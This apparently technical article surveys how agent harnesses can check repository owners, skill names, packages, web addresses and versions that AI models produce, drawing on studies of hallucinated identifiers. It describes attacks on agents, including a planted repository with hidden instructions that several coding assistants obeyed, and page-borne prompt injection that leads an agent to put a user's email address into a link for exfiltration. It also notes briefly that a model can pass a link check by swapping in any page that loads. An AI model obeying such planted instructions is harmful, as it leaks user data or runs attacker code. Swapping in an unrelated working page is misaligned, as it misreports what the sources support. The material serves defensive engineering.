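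This can fail if the documentation itself contains a wrong name, as Hertz found on about 2% of the domains in the llms.txt survey, or if attackers have taken over the publisher's account, as they did at Red Hat. The agent also has to find the right website or repository first, and it may try to name that from memory too.

### How well looking up works for repositories

The main evidence that looking up identifiers works comes from *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026), a study of coding agents. It examines requests to clone a repository, which means copying it from GitHub to the user's machine. A GitHub address contains an owner and a repository name, but people often remember only the repository name, so the agent has to supply the owner.

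The researchers first tested six models without tools. They asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 15 repositories. Ten dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending projects. For these, the models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for the other five, which were created between 2013 and 2018. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent repositories, with 72.3% of its answers wrong, while two Gemini 2.5 models were wrong every time. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the owner name was free for anyone to register.

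Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the models could name a recent repository's owner only if the repository had appeared before their training ended. But the old repositories were also much more popular, each with more than 180,000 GitHub stars, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. Models may therefore do much worse on little-known old repositories.

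The researchers then tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. They used three models, five recent repositories and up to nine wordings of the request. Of the 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address. The address was correct in 877 of the 939 runs where the agent searched the web first (93.4%), compared with 4 of the 442 where it didn't (0.9%).

The researchers let the agent choose whether to search instead of assigning searches at random, and its choice depended heavily on the model and the wording. The table gives averages over the five repositories for two of the models. GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini.

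| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Because of this, the agent might have searched mostly in runs that would have succeeded anyway, but other results make that unlikely. In the test without tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the owner of four of these five repositories wrong in all 100 attempts, so they would almost certainly have failed from memory in Cursor CLI too. In another test, on ten recent repositories, Sonnet 4.5 was right in every run where it searched and in no others.

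Two versions of Cursor CLI, tested with Gemini 3 Flash on one recent repository, give similar evidence. The older version searched in 5 to 15% of runs and was wrong in 65 to 75%. When told to "clone" the repository, the newer version searched in 95% of runs and was wrong in 5.6%, but it still rarely searched when asked to print the command.

The study cannot show how often a search would have succeeded in the runs where the agent skipped it. Searching can also fail when several projects share a name. For one of the five repositories, Gemini searched every time it was told to "clone" it, but still gave the wrong address 55% of the time. For the other four, it was wrong at most 6% of the time. In such cases, the agent needs another detail, such as what the project does or who maintains it, and should ask for one if the request doesn't include it.

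Coding agents also differ in how often they search. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of 500 runs on the recent repositories, and 82% of the usable addresses it produced were wrong. To see what agents would do with a wrong address, Spira and colleagues registered an owner name that models often invented and put a copy of the project under it. Six coding assistants cloned the copy in 35 to 100% of runs. In 20 to 65% of runs, they also carried out instructions the researchers had hidden in it.

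The researchers suggest changing the tool that fetches repositories so that it cannot run until the agent has searched. By their figures, this would prevent most of the errors. The harness should also compare the address in the command with the search results, because an agent can search and still use an address from memory.

### Skills with two names

ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, lists more than 56,000 skills. Each has a display name and a separate identifier for the install command, and the two can be very different. A user who copies the display name from the catalogue has therefore not given the agent the identifier it needs.

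Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their display names, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 installs, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered before the study. The other 13 were correct. The errors also occurred with other models and assistants. In a test of one popular skill, four models chose the wrong identifier in all 40 attempts. In another test, three assistants chose unregistered identifiers in 85 of 90 attempts.

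The researchers chose skills whose names were likely to cause mistakes, so these figures are not error rates for skills in general. They also published harmless copies of the real skills under the wrong identifiers, so that other users who made the same mistake would still get a working skill. ClawHub's search could return these copies, which may have led to more wrong installs.

Searching the registry doesn't always help. In these tests, when OpenClaw was unsure, it searched ClawHub and installed the top result, never asking the user to choose. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English search did not return the right skill in the first ten results.

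ClawHub's own installation instructions, which the assistant reads before each install, seem to cause part of the problem. Without these instructions, six chat models no longer gave the most common wrong identifier for one skill, but they invented install commands for other registries instead.

A harness can avoid this guesswork by requiring the full identifier, including the owner, from the skill's catalogue page. It can then show the user the skill's owner and description before installing it. The owner's name alone is weak evidence because skill registries rarely verify publishers, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

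### Is it old and widely used enough to trust?

Most malicious lookalike packages contain malware from their first day, so a minimum package age keeps them out if somebody finds them before they reach it. But *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar et al., 2025) found that in 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm (13.3%), the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release. A harness that checks only the package's age can miss these attacks. It should also check the age of the release, because the version with the malware is new even if the package isn't.

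A cooldown is the minimum age a release must reach before a package manager will install it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested cooldowns on 41 known malicious releases. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. A rule in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, caught only 17. It rejects a release that has weaker evidence of who published it than earlier releases had.

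Cooldowns are now easy to set up. npm added one in February 2026, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), and pip 26.1 accepts the option `--uploaded-prior-to P4D`, which ignores anything uploaded in the last four days (InfoQ, 2026). *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay to keep software stable, because npm publishers could withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it and break the projects that used it.

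A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware during the wait. That is likely for a popular package such as `eslint-config-prettier`, which was among the 41 cases. A malicious package with an invented name may have so few users that nobody reports it within a week. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

Download counts can mislead too. ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists 32,992 downloads in a month for `tabula`, a package last released more than 13 years ago. Some of those downloads may come from people who wanted `tabula-py`, but `tabula` would still pass most tests of age and use. The empty `huggingface-cli` package also had many downloads.

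### Detectors that combine several signals

Raj and Sahu's detector first checks whether the package exists. If it does, a second layer classifies it with a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Eight of the ten features describe the package's name, including its length, its similarity to popular names and whether it contains words like "ai" or "pro". The other two are the number of maintainers PyPI lists and whether the package has a GitHub link.

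The researchers trained and tested the classifier on names from seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. Its F1 scores were 0.83 to 1.00, but each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names, so the scores are very uncertain. A rule that flags only packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 of 0.99 compared with the classifier's 0.98.

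Both methods have the same weaknesses. PyPI's public data usually doesn't show a project's maintainers, and honest new packages often look suspicious. An attacker can also add a GitHub link, which Raj and Sahu did not test. The full system, which also retried failed requests, produced code with no flagged names for 228 of the 300 requests. That figure does not measure how many bad names the detector missed.

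The detector also has a list of 24 import names and the packages they come from, such as `cv2` from `opencv-python`. It uses the list only if PyPI has no package with the import name, because an attacker could register that name, and the detector should then examine the registered package instead of assuming it is the real one. As a result, the detector can flag a correct `import PIL`, because PyPI has a package called `pil`. A harness can avoid both problems by treating import names and package names as different types. It translates `PIL` to Pillow in an import statement, but checks `pil` as written in an install command.

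The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, from June 2026, gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Each rule starts with two numbers, a and b, and a probability of a/(a + b) that a flagged name is invented or hostile. If PyPI has no package with the name, a is 98 and b is 2, which gives 0.98. If the package is less than 180 days old and lists no author, the numbers are 3 and 7, which gives 0.30. When reviewers have confirmed s flags from a rule and rejected f of them, its probability becomes

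(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

The value of the rule for young packages would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 after 20 false alarms and no confirmed cases. The developers based the starting value on judgement rather than data.

The detector was tested on 1,734 code samples from six models, including two smaller open ones, CodeLlama 7B and Codestral 22B. With registry lookups alone, 95.6% of its flags were correct, and it found 88.1% of the samples with invented imports. The rules for young packages added ten flags, all for the same two packages, and lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5%.

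But the test counted every package on PyPI as real, so those ten flags were errors by definition. Flagging a hostile package on PyPI would also have counted as an error, even though the added rules are meant to find such packages. The developers did not determine whether the two packages were harmful. The results for registry lookups are also hard to interpret because the correct answers came from the same kind of lookup.

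All the invented imports came from the 600 samples whose prompts asked for obscure or made-up libraries. The other 1,134 samples, for ordinary tasks with well-known libraries, had none. A detector like this may therefore raise few alarms in routine work, though the result doesn't cover open-ended requests where the model must choose the library.

A probability lets a team set separate thresholds for review and blocking, such as the developers' example of 0.20 for review and 0.90 for blocking. With these values, the harness would block a name that isn't on PyPI and send a new package with no author to a person for review.

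ConfuGuard and AgentGuard find the real package that a suspicious one may be imitating. Jiang and colleagues report that checking metadata as well as names cut ConfuGuard's false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. In ConfuGuard's first three months of use at a security company, analysts confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were attacks. It takes an average of 6.8 seconds to check a package.

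AgentGuard also compares the two packages' size, files, dependencies and code, on the theory that malware rarely contains the whole library it imitates. An attacker could defeat this by copying the library and adding a few malicious lines. Both systems, like typosquatting tools, are less useful for invented names that resemble no real package.

### Is the exact release pinned?

A check applies only to the release the harness examined. If the command gives only the package name, pip may install a newer release next time. Pinning the version prevents this, and a hash confirms that the downloaded file is the one the harness examined. For a repository, the harness can pin the commit, which identifies one exact state of the files.

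*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. A skill included a script that named a dependency without a version. When a reviewer examined the skill, the dependency was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install that version the next time it ran, even though the skill had not changed. Pinning the dependency's version would have prevented this.

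Pinning only the packages that a project names directly is not enough. In simulations of npm installs at past dates, *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that this increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies, because of the way npm chooses versions. It also left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. A lock file solves the problem of exposure to malicious updates because it also pins indirect dependencies. InfoQ reports that pip 26.1 has experimental support for installing from a standard lock file, `pylock.toml`. One such file for two of Willison's tools and their dependencies was 519 lines long.

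A pinned release can still contain malware, and a pinned project gets no security fixes until somebody changes the version. Each new version should go through the same checks on release age and contents.

### One package through all four checks

Suppose a user asks for a library that reads tables from PDFs, and the agent proposes `pip install tabula` from memory. The agent generated the package name itself, so the harness checks it before running the command.

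1. PyPI has a package called `tabula`. The harness continues, but does not approve the installation yet.
2. The description on PyPI's *tabula* page is "Ascii table", with no mention of PDFs. A search for the PDF library leads to its documentation. There, in tabula-py's *FAQ*, the maintainers advise users with an import problem to uninstall `tabula` and install `tabula-py`. The harness rejects `tabula` and starts again with `tabula-py`.
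3. PyPI has `tabula-py` too, and the description on PyPI's *tabula-py* page is about reading tables from PDFs. The name also matches the install command in the maintainers' documentation. The harness accepts it as the intended project.
4. According to ecosyste.ms' *tabula-py* page, the first release was already more than eight years old in April 2025. In January 2026, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page showed 54 versions and 382,822 downloads in a month. The package passes on age and use. The latest release was then more than a year old, so the agent should tell the user that updates are infrequent.
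5. The harness pins version 2.10.0 with the SHA-256 hash that PyPI lists for the file, and creates a lock file for the dependencies. If these pass the team's cooldown, it installs the package. The library also needs Java, which pip does not install, so the agent has to check for that separately.

If the search had found two libraries that both fitted the request, the harness should have stopped at the identity check and shown the user both descriptions, because download counts could not have established which one the user meant.

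## Checking web addresses

A harness can look up a package name in one registry, but nobody keeps a complete list of web addresses. The obvious test is to open the address and see whether a page loads. This catches many invented addresses, but the page may be the wrong one, and the request can do harm.

### How often cited addresses fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) conducted the largest study of the addresses that models cite, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked 53,090 addresses from answers to 100 research questions and 168,021 from answers to expert questions in 32 fields. All the models they compared could search the web.

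In the first set, 5 to 18% of each system's addresses did not resolve, meaning the server returned an error or never replied. The researchers judged that 3 to 13% had never existed. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Did not resolve | Judged invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
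| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The ten systems together produced 23,269 addresses, so the total of 53,090 apparently includes models that the researchers left out of the comparison.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent addresses more often than models that search once. But they tested only two such agents, and the result is due to Google's. OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

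In the second set, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addresses did not resolve, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took these addresses from the records of the models' search tools, so most of the failures are probably dead links in a search index rather than addresses the models made up.

### Telling dead pages from invented ones

An address can fail because the model made it up or because somebody has since removed the page. To separate the two, Rao and colleagues looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the page as dead if the archive had a copy from any date, and the address as invented if it had none.

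This test can be wrong in both directions. The archive has no copy of many real pages, and when one of them disappears, the test counts its address as invented. Some websites return a page for any address under their domain, even a made-up one. If the archive saved such a page and the site later closed, the test would count an invented address as dead. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive push those rates up, and the researchers did not measure which error is larger.

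Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) later used the same categories in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* and found "invented" addresses even among those that search engines had returned. Search engines normally return pages they have visited, so many of these addresses probably led to real pages that vanished before the archive copied them.

### Newer models

Rao and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, and newer measurements show lower rates of invented addresses. Amani and colleagues analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between 1 and 2% of the cited addresses counted as invented. At most about 5% came from the model's memory, since the rest appeared in the search results.

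Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the cited links worked.

These low rates depend on search. *Octen-WebGR* (October 2026), a paper on training models to recall web addresses, also tested current models from memory alone, using queries from people who wanted a particular page. GPT-6 Astra's first guess was the right address for 37.5% of queries, and Claude Opus 5.5's was right for 36.8%. Both named the right website about 52% of the time, so they often gave the right site but the wrong page.

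A rule that made the agent search instead of using any address it remembered would reject about three right addresses for every five wrong ones. The same rule for packages would reject 19 to 27 real names for each invented one, so the rule rejects far fewer correct answers per error caught when it is applied to web addresses. Some of the "wrong" addresses may have led to useful pages, though, because the test accepted only one answer.

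### urlhealth

Rao and colleagues also published urlhealth, a program of 83 lines that an agent can call to check an address. It works in four steps:

1. It sends the server a HEAD request, which asks for the status of a page without its content. If the server does not accept this, urlhealth requests the page itself.
2. If the server returns code 200, meaning success, urlhealth labels the address "live".
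3. If the server returns code 404, meaning "not found", urlhealth looks in the Wayback Machine. It labels the address "dead" if the archive has a copy and "likely hallucinated" if not.
4. It labels everything else "unknown", including refused requests and failed connections.

To test it, the researchers gave three models 435 of the expert questions and let them check and replace their own citations over several rounds.

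| Model | Did not resolve, without urlhealth | Did not resolve, with urlhealth | Unknown, with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The final rates leave out the unknown addresses, which were 10 to 20% of the addresses the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 unknown addresses from the earlier test in a real browser, 32% showed a normal page and 57% belonged to working sites that blocked the visit, for example with a paywall. Only 11% were dead. If the same share of the unknown addresses in the table were dead, the true failure rates would be about 1.2 to 3%, which is still a large improvement for GPT-5.1 but a smaller one for Claude.

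The unknown label also includes the addresses that matter most for security, those on unregistered domains that an attacker can register. Connections to these domains fail, so urlhealth returns "unknown" instead of "likely hallucinated". In the browser test, nearly half of the addresses that had failed to connect were dead. A harness that uses urlhealth should therefore look up the domain separately when a connection fails.

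A model also has to act on the result of a check. In an early trial with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the addresses in the final answers still did not work. The model called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Software could have deleted the flagged addresses without relying on the model to respond.

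The experiment measured whether the addresses worked but not whether the pages supported the answers. A model can pass such a test by replacing a correct source whose address no longer works with any page that loads.

### Why a page that answers may be the wrong one

Checking that a link works confirms that the page exists, but not that it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. GPT-5.4's links all worked, but the pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%, and the worst 24.4%. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 search more, by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17%, while nearly all the links still worked.

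Agents rarely open the pages they cite, so they would often miss a wrong page. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fetched only 36 of the 3,060 links it cited. It may have read extracts in the search results, but an extract doesn't show whether the rest of the page fits the task.

Some sites return code 200 with a "not found" page, or send every unknown address to the home page. A status check counts the address as live in both cases. A request to a familiar domain can also redirect to a different one, so the harness should follow redirects and compare the final domain with the one the user meant.

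The page may also belong to an attacker who has copied the real one, so it loads and looks right to the agent.

### Unit 42's study of invented domains

In June 2026, Unit 42 published a study of this risk, which it calls "phantom squatting". It is like slopsquatting, but with domains instead of package names. Unit 42's parent company sells security products, and the report promotes those that block such domains.

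The researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, asking for things like billing portals and developer pages. They ran the prompts on two small, fast models from April and June 2025, at three temperatures, and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. Security databases had already flagged 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious. About two-thirds of the flagged addresses involved malware, and 16% involved phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords.

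Another 809,455 addresses, about 37%, did not lead to any server. The researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains among the failed addresses, but it also reports that only 10.8% of those addresses, or about 87,000, were on unregistered domains. Since 87,000 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains, the total is uncertain. Even the smaller figure would give attackers many domains to choose from.

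The company watched these domains and found that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after its models first produced them. On 8 March 2026, the models produced a domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace, in some runs even at the lowest temperature. An attacker registered it on 31 March and put up a fake shop that collected card details. In another case, an attacker used a domain to offer a malicious Android app 51 days after the models first produced it.

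These cases show that models and attackers come up with the same names, but the attackers may not have used a model to choose them. Many of the names join a brand to an ordinary word such as "login" or "business", as phishing domains did long before language models. An attacker registered one of the names, which imitates a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The attacker in the marketplace case built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, but Unit 42 presents no evidence that the assistant suggested the domain, or that a model sent any victim there.

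For a harness, the cause of a guessed domain matters less than the result, because the domain may be hostile either way. Blocklists offer little protection at first, since a domain registered today has no history of abuse. The domain's age is more useful, because if the model produced a domain from memory and somebody registered it last week, the model can't have learned it from a real page in its training data. Attackers can also show a harmless page to automated visitors and a fake one to people, so a clean scan doesn't prove the site is safe.

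### Opening an address is itself an action

When a harness opens an address to test it, the server receives the full address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this can leak private data. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If hidden instructions on a page persuade the agent to add a user's email address to a link, the attacker can read the email address in the log. The data leaks even if the page doesn't exist, because the server receives the address before it answers "not found".

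A second risk is that the page's text may contain a prompt injection, which matters if that text is passed to the model. Opening an address can also trigger an action, such as confirming a subscription or using up a one-time login link.

Asking the user to check a link can cause the same leak. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may fetch a page to show a preview as soon as its link appears in a message. The security company PromptArmor warns that this can send data to an attacker even if nobody clicks the link, and reports that the assistant OpenClaw is exposed by default when people use it through Telegram. A harness that asks for approval in a chat should show the address in a form that the app won't preview.

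A harness can use quieter tests first.

| Test | Who receives the address | What the test can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the session's record of origins | Nobody | Where the address came from | Errors in the source |
| Search a local index of public pages | Nobody | A crawler found the page independently | New, private and unlisted pages |
| Search an online archive | The archive | A page once existed there | Pages the archive never copied |
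| Look up the domain's records | Domain servers, which receive only the domain | Whether the domain exists and when somebody registered it | Made-up pages on real domains |
| Send a HEAD request | The website | Whether the server accepts the address now | Wrong or hostile pages |
| Request the whole page | The website | Whether the content fits the request | Convincing copies |

A HEAD request keeps the page's text away from the model, but it leaks as much data as a full request because it sends the same address. Looking up the full host name can also leak data, since an attacker can have data placed in a subdomain. The harness should therefore look up only the registered domain, such as `example.org`.

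Take the earlier example of an agent that found `https://docs.example.org/start` in a search and guessed `https://docs.example.org/api/tables`. The harness can handle the guess as follows:

1. It finds from its record that the domain came from the search and the model made up the rest.
2. It looks for the exact address in a local index. If the address is there, the agent may open it and check that the content fits.
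3. If not, the agent opens the start page, which it did retrieve, and looks for a link to the tables page. It can also search for the page by its subject.
4. If neither works, the harness removes anything after a question mark, where websites usually expect data, and sends a HEAD request. It passes only the result to the model. If the path itself could contain private data, it skips this step and asks the user.

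The third step usually makes the fourth unnecessary and provides better evidence, since a link on the project's own site shows that the maintainers consider the page theirs. Repository addresses also need the owner check described in the section on packages.

### Tools that open only known addresses

To prevent data leaks, Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. OpenAI chose a different rule for the same purpose.

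The fetch tool's current documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, lists three accepted sources for web addresses: the user's messages, results from the developer's own tools, and earlier results from Anthropic's search and fetch tools. Any other address produces the error `url_not_in_prior_context`. Developers can switch off any source or limit it to particular tools, so they can exclude a tool that runs Claude's code without blocking addresses from their other tools.

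OpenAI's rule does not depend on the conversation. The company runs a crawler that records public pages without access to any user's data. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the address probably contains no private data, and the agent may load it. Otherwise, the software directs the agent to another site or warns the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the information that would leave the conversation, and that the same system covers the Atlas browser and the deep research agent.

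A security researcher's commentary, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, notes that addresses that the user types in a chat also count as safe for that chat.

The two rules make different mistakes.

| Address | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known public page that the model recalls correctly | Refuses | Allows |
| Made-up page on a real site | Refuses | Warns or refuses |
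| Page published an hour ago, linked from a page the agent has read | Allows | Probably warns or refuses |
| Unlisted page whose address came from the developer's own tool | Allows | Warns or refuses |
| Hostile page linked from a page the agent has read | Allows | Allows if the crawler has seen it |

Anthropic's rule blocks addresses that Claude remembers or works out, even when they are correct. For example, Claude can't work out the address of a list's second page after seeing only the first and then open it. The rule also blocks addresses that appear only in the system prompt, where developers often put links to their documentation, and those from MCP connectors, which link the model to outside services. Separate limits block addresses longer than 250 characters and some that seem to contain a password or key. Developers can make a system-prompt address usable by repeating it in a user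 message. In most other cases, Claude can search for the page and use the address once it appears in the results.

OpenAI's rule is more likely to stop an agent from reading recent, private or personalised pages, because a public crawler won't have recorded them. The company considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it as the main defence, partly because links on trusted sites can redirect elsewhere. It also expected a strict list to produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them. People could learn to click through the current rule's warnings too, if an agent often works with new or unlisted pages.

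Neither rule shows that a page is the right one or safe to read. OpenAI says its rule does not guarantee trustworthy content, and an attacker's domain passes once the crawler has found it. An agent can also leak small amounts of information through its choice of which known pages to open. Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a while so that an agent never requests the same address twice in a session. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic also warned of remaining risk and advised developers who handle sensitive data to limit the tool to known safe domains or switch it off.

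The rules also apply only to the tools that contain them. Anthropic's web fetch tool runs on the company's servers, but according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the browser tools run entirely in the developer's browser. An agent that can use such a browser, or download pages from a command line, could still open an address that the fetch tool refused. The harness needs to apply the same check to every tool that can send a request.

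## Checking versions, file paths and resource IDs

An agent can name the right package but request the wrong version. Registries list the versions they hold, so a harness can check a version much as it checks a package name. File paths and resource IDs have no public list, so a harness can find out what they refer to only by checking the user's machine or cloud account. Acting on a wrong path or ID can destroy data even when no attacker is involved.

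### Three kinds of version error

| Error | Example | What happens | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version does not exist | A model recalls a real package but makes up a release number | The installation fails | The registry's list of releases |
| The version exists but is outdated or vulnerable | `junit-jupiter` 5.11.4, when the newest release is 6.1.3 | It installs normally | The newest release in the registry, and a database of known vulnerabilities |
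| The version is sound but does not fit the project | A current Kotlin compiler in a project written for Java 7 | It may install and then fail to build | The project's settings, a build and its tests |

A made-up version is less dangerous than a made-up package name. Only a package's owner can publish new versions of it, so an outsider can't register the missing one and wait. Outdated versions are more troublesome because they install without an error. (An attacker can also write a vulnerable version into a project's setup files, as Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, show.)

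### How often models choose bad versions

Sonatype gave models the name and current version of a package and asked which version to upgrade to, without letting them look anything up. In the first test, *From Guesswork to Grounded*, 27.76% of GPT-5's 36,870 recommendations were for versions that did not exist. The follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, compared seven models on about 37,000 package versions from company software. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up about one version in four, and the best newer ones made up about one in 16.

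The newer models also advised "no change" more often, for about a third of packages instead of a sixth. Sonatype, which sells version data for agents, warns that this advice leaves vulnerabilities in place. The models that gave it most often left 800 to 900 serious ones this way. But 93 to 95% of the "no change" advice concerned versions with no known vulnerability, and recommending a made-up version would not have fixed the vulnerable ones either. Across all their advice, Claude Opus 4.6 left about 4,100 serious vulnerabilities and Sonnet 3.7 about 5,300. Elsewhere the same report gives different totals, from 10,830 to 14,325, and ranks GPT-5 best, so it is unclear whether the newest models give safer advice than GPT-5 did.

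On 397 packages chosen for their difficulty, the small model GPT-5 Nano made up 88.9% of versions from memory but only 6.8% when it could look them up through Sonatype's service. Claude Opus 4.6, without a lookup tool, made up 32.0%. Nano had already failed on more than half of these packages, which inflates the 88.9% figure.

Agents with ordinary tools make fewer errors of this kind, but they still choose old versions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks, three times each. Each task described a feature that a popular package could provide, without naming one. The researchers called a version stale if the agent's declaration ruled out the newest release.

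| Where the package came from | Claude Code with Opus 5.5, stale runs | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests and releases automatically, accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. It has no command for adding a component, so both agents typed versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was v7.0.1. In Python and JavaScript, they mostly used package manager commands that fetch the newest release. Opus also did better than DeepSeek in Maven because it queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs, compared with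 14 for DeepSeek.

The experiment did not measure vulnerabilities, and a stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) collected 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each package added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

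| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the fix needed a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Fixing the vulnerable versions that agents chose required a major upgrade more often than fixing those that humans chose, and major upgrades can break existing code. This would fit with models recalling old versions from training, though Singla and colleagues did not test the cause. They also warn that agents and humans may have worked on different tasks. Human pull requests contained about six times as many dependency changes each, which supports that warning. Humans also introduced more vulnerable versions, about 10 per 100 pull requests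 compared with 3 for agents.

### Looking a version up

A harness can check a version in four steps, before the agent writes it into a project file or installs it.

1. It asks the registry for the package's releases. If the version is missing, it gives the agent the real ones.
2. It looks the version up in a vulnerability database and, if necessary, finds the nearest patched release.
3. It compares the version with the newest release that has passed the team's cooldown. If the agent chose an older one, it asks for a reason.
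4. It has the package manager choose a compatible set of versions and write the lock file, then builds the project and runs its tests.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, does the first step and a stricter form of the third. It blocks any declaration that excludes the newest release and gives the agent the text to write instead. 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs that began with a stale version ended on the newest release.

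The strict rule would reject a week-old release in favour of one published an hour ago, which defeats the purpose of a cooldown. It can also reject a version that the agent chose for good reason. Both agents picked old Kotlin releases for the project that had to run on Java 7, and DeepSeek found a suitable one by trying older and older releases until the build worked, which a registry lookup could not have replaced.

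The source of the lookup matters too. DeepSeek twice queried a Maven search service with an outdated index, which returned an old version as the newest. It also distrusted correct suggestions from YUL. These were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs it suspected a prompt injection. In one of those runs, it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". It accepted some suggestions after checking them against the project's official tags on GitHub.

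The declaration `requests>=2.31.0` allows the newest release, but an old lock file can still hold the project at an earlier one, so the harness should also check the version in the lock file. The package manager, not the model, should write the lock file's hashes. In GitHub Actions, the harness can pin a commit hash instead of a version tag, as it does for a repository, because an action's owner can move the tag `v4` to different code.

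### Why the action matters more than the path

How an agent checks a file path should depend on the action. Reading from a wrong path does little harm, but writing to one can overwrite a file, and deleting one can remove a whole folder.

| Action | Check before it runs |
|---|---|
| Read | None |
| Create | Nothing exists at the path |
| Edit | The agent has read the file, and the file has not changed since |
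| Move | The source exists, and the destination is an existing folder or an unused name |
| Delete | A listing shows exactly what will disappear, and the user's request covers it |

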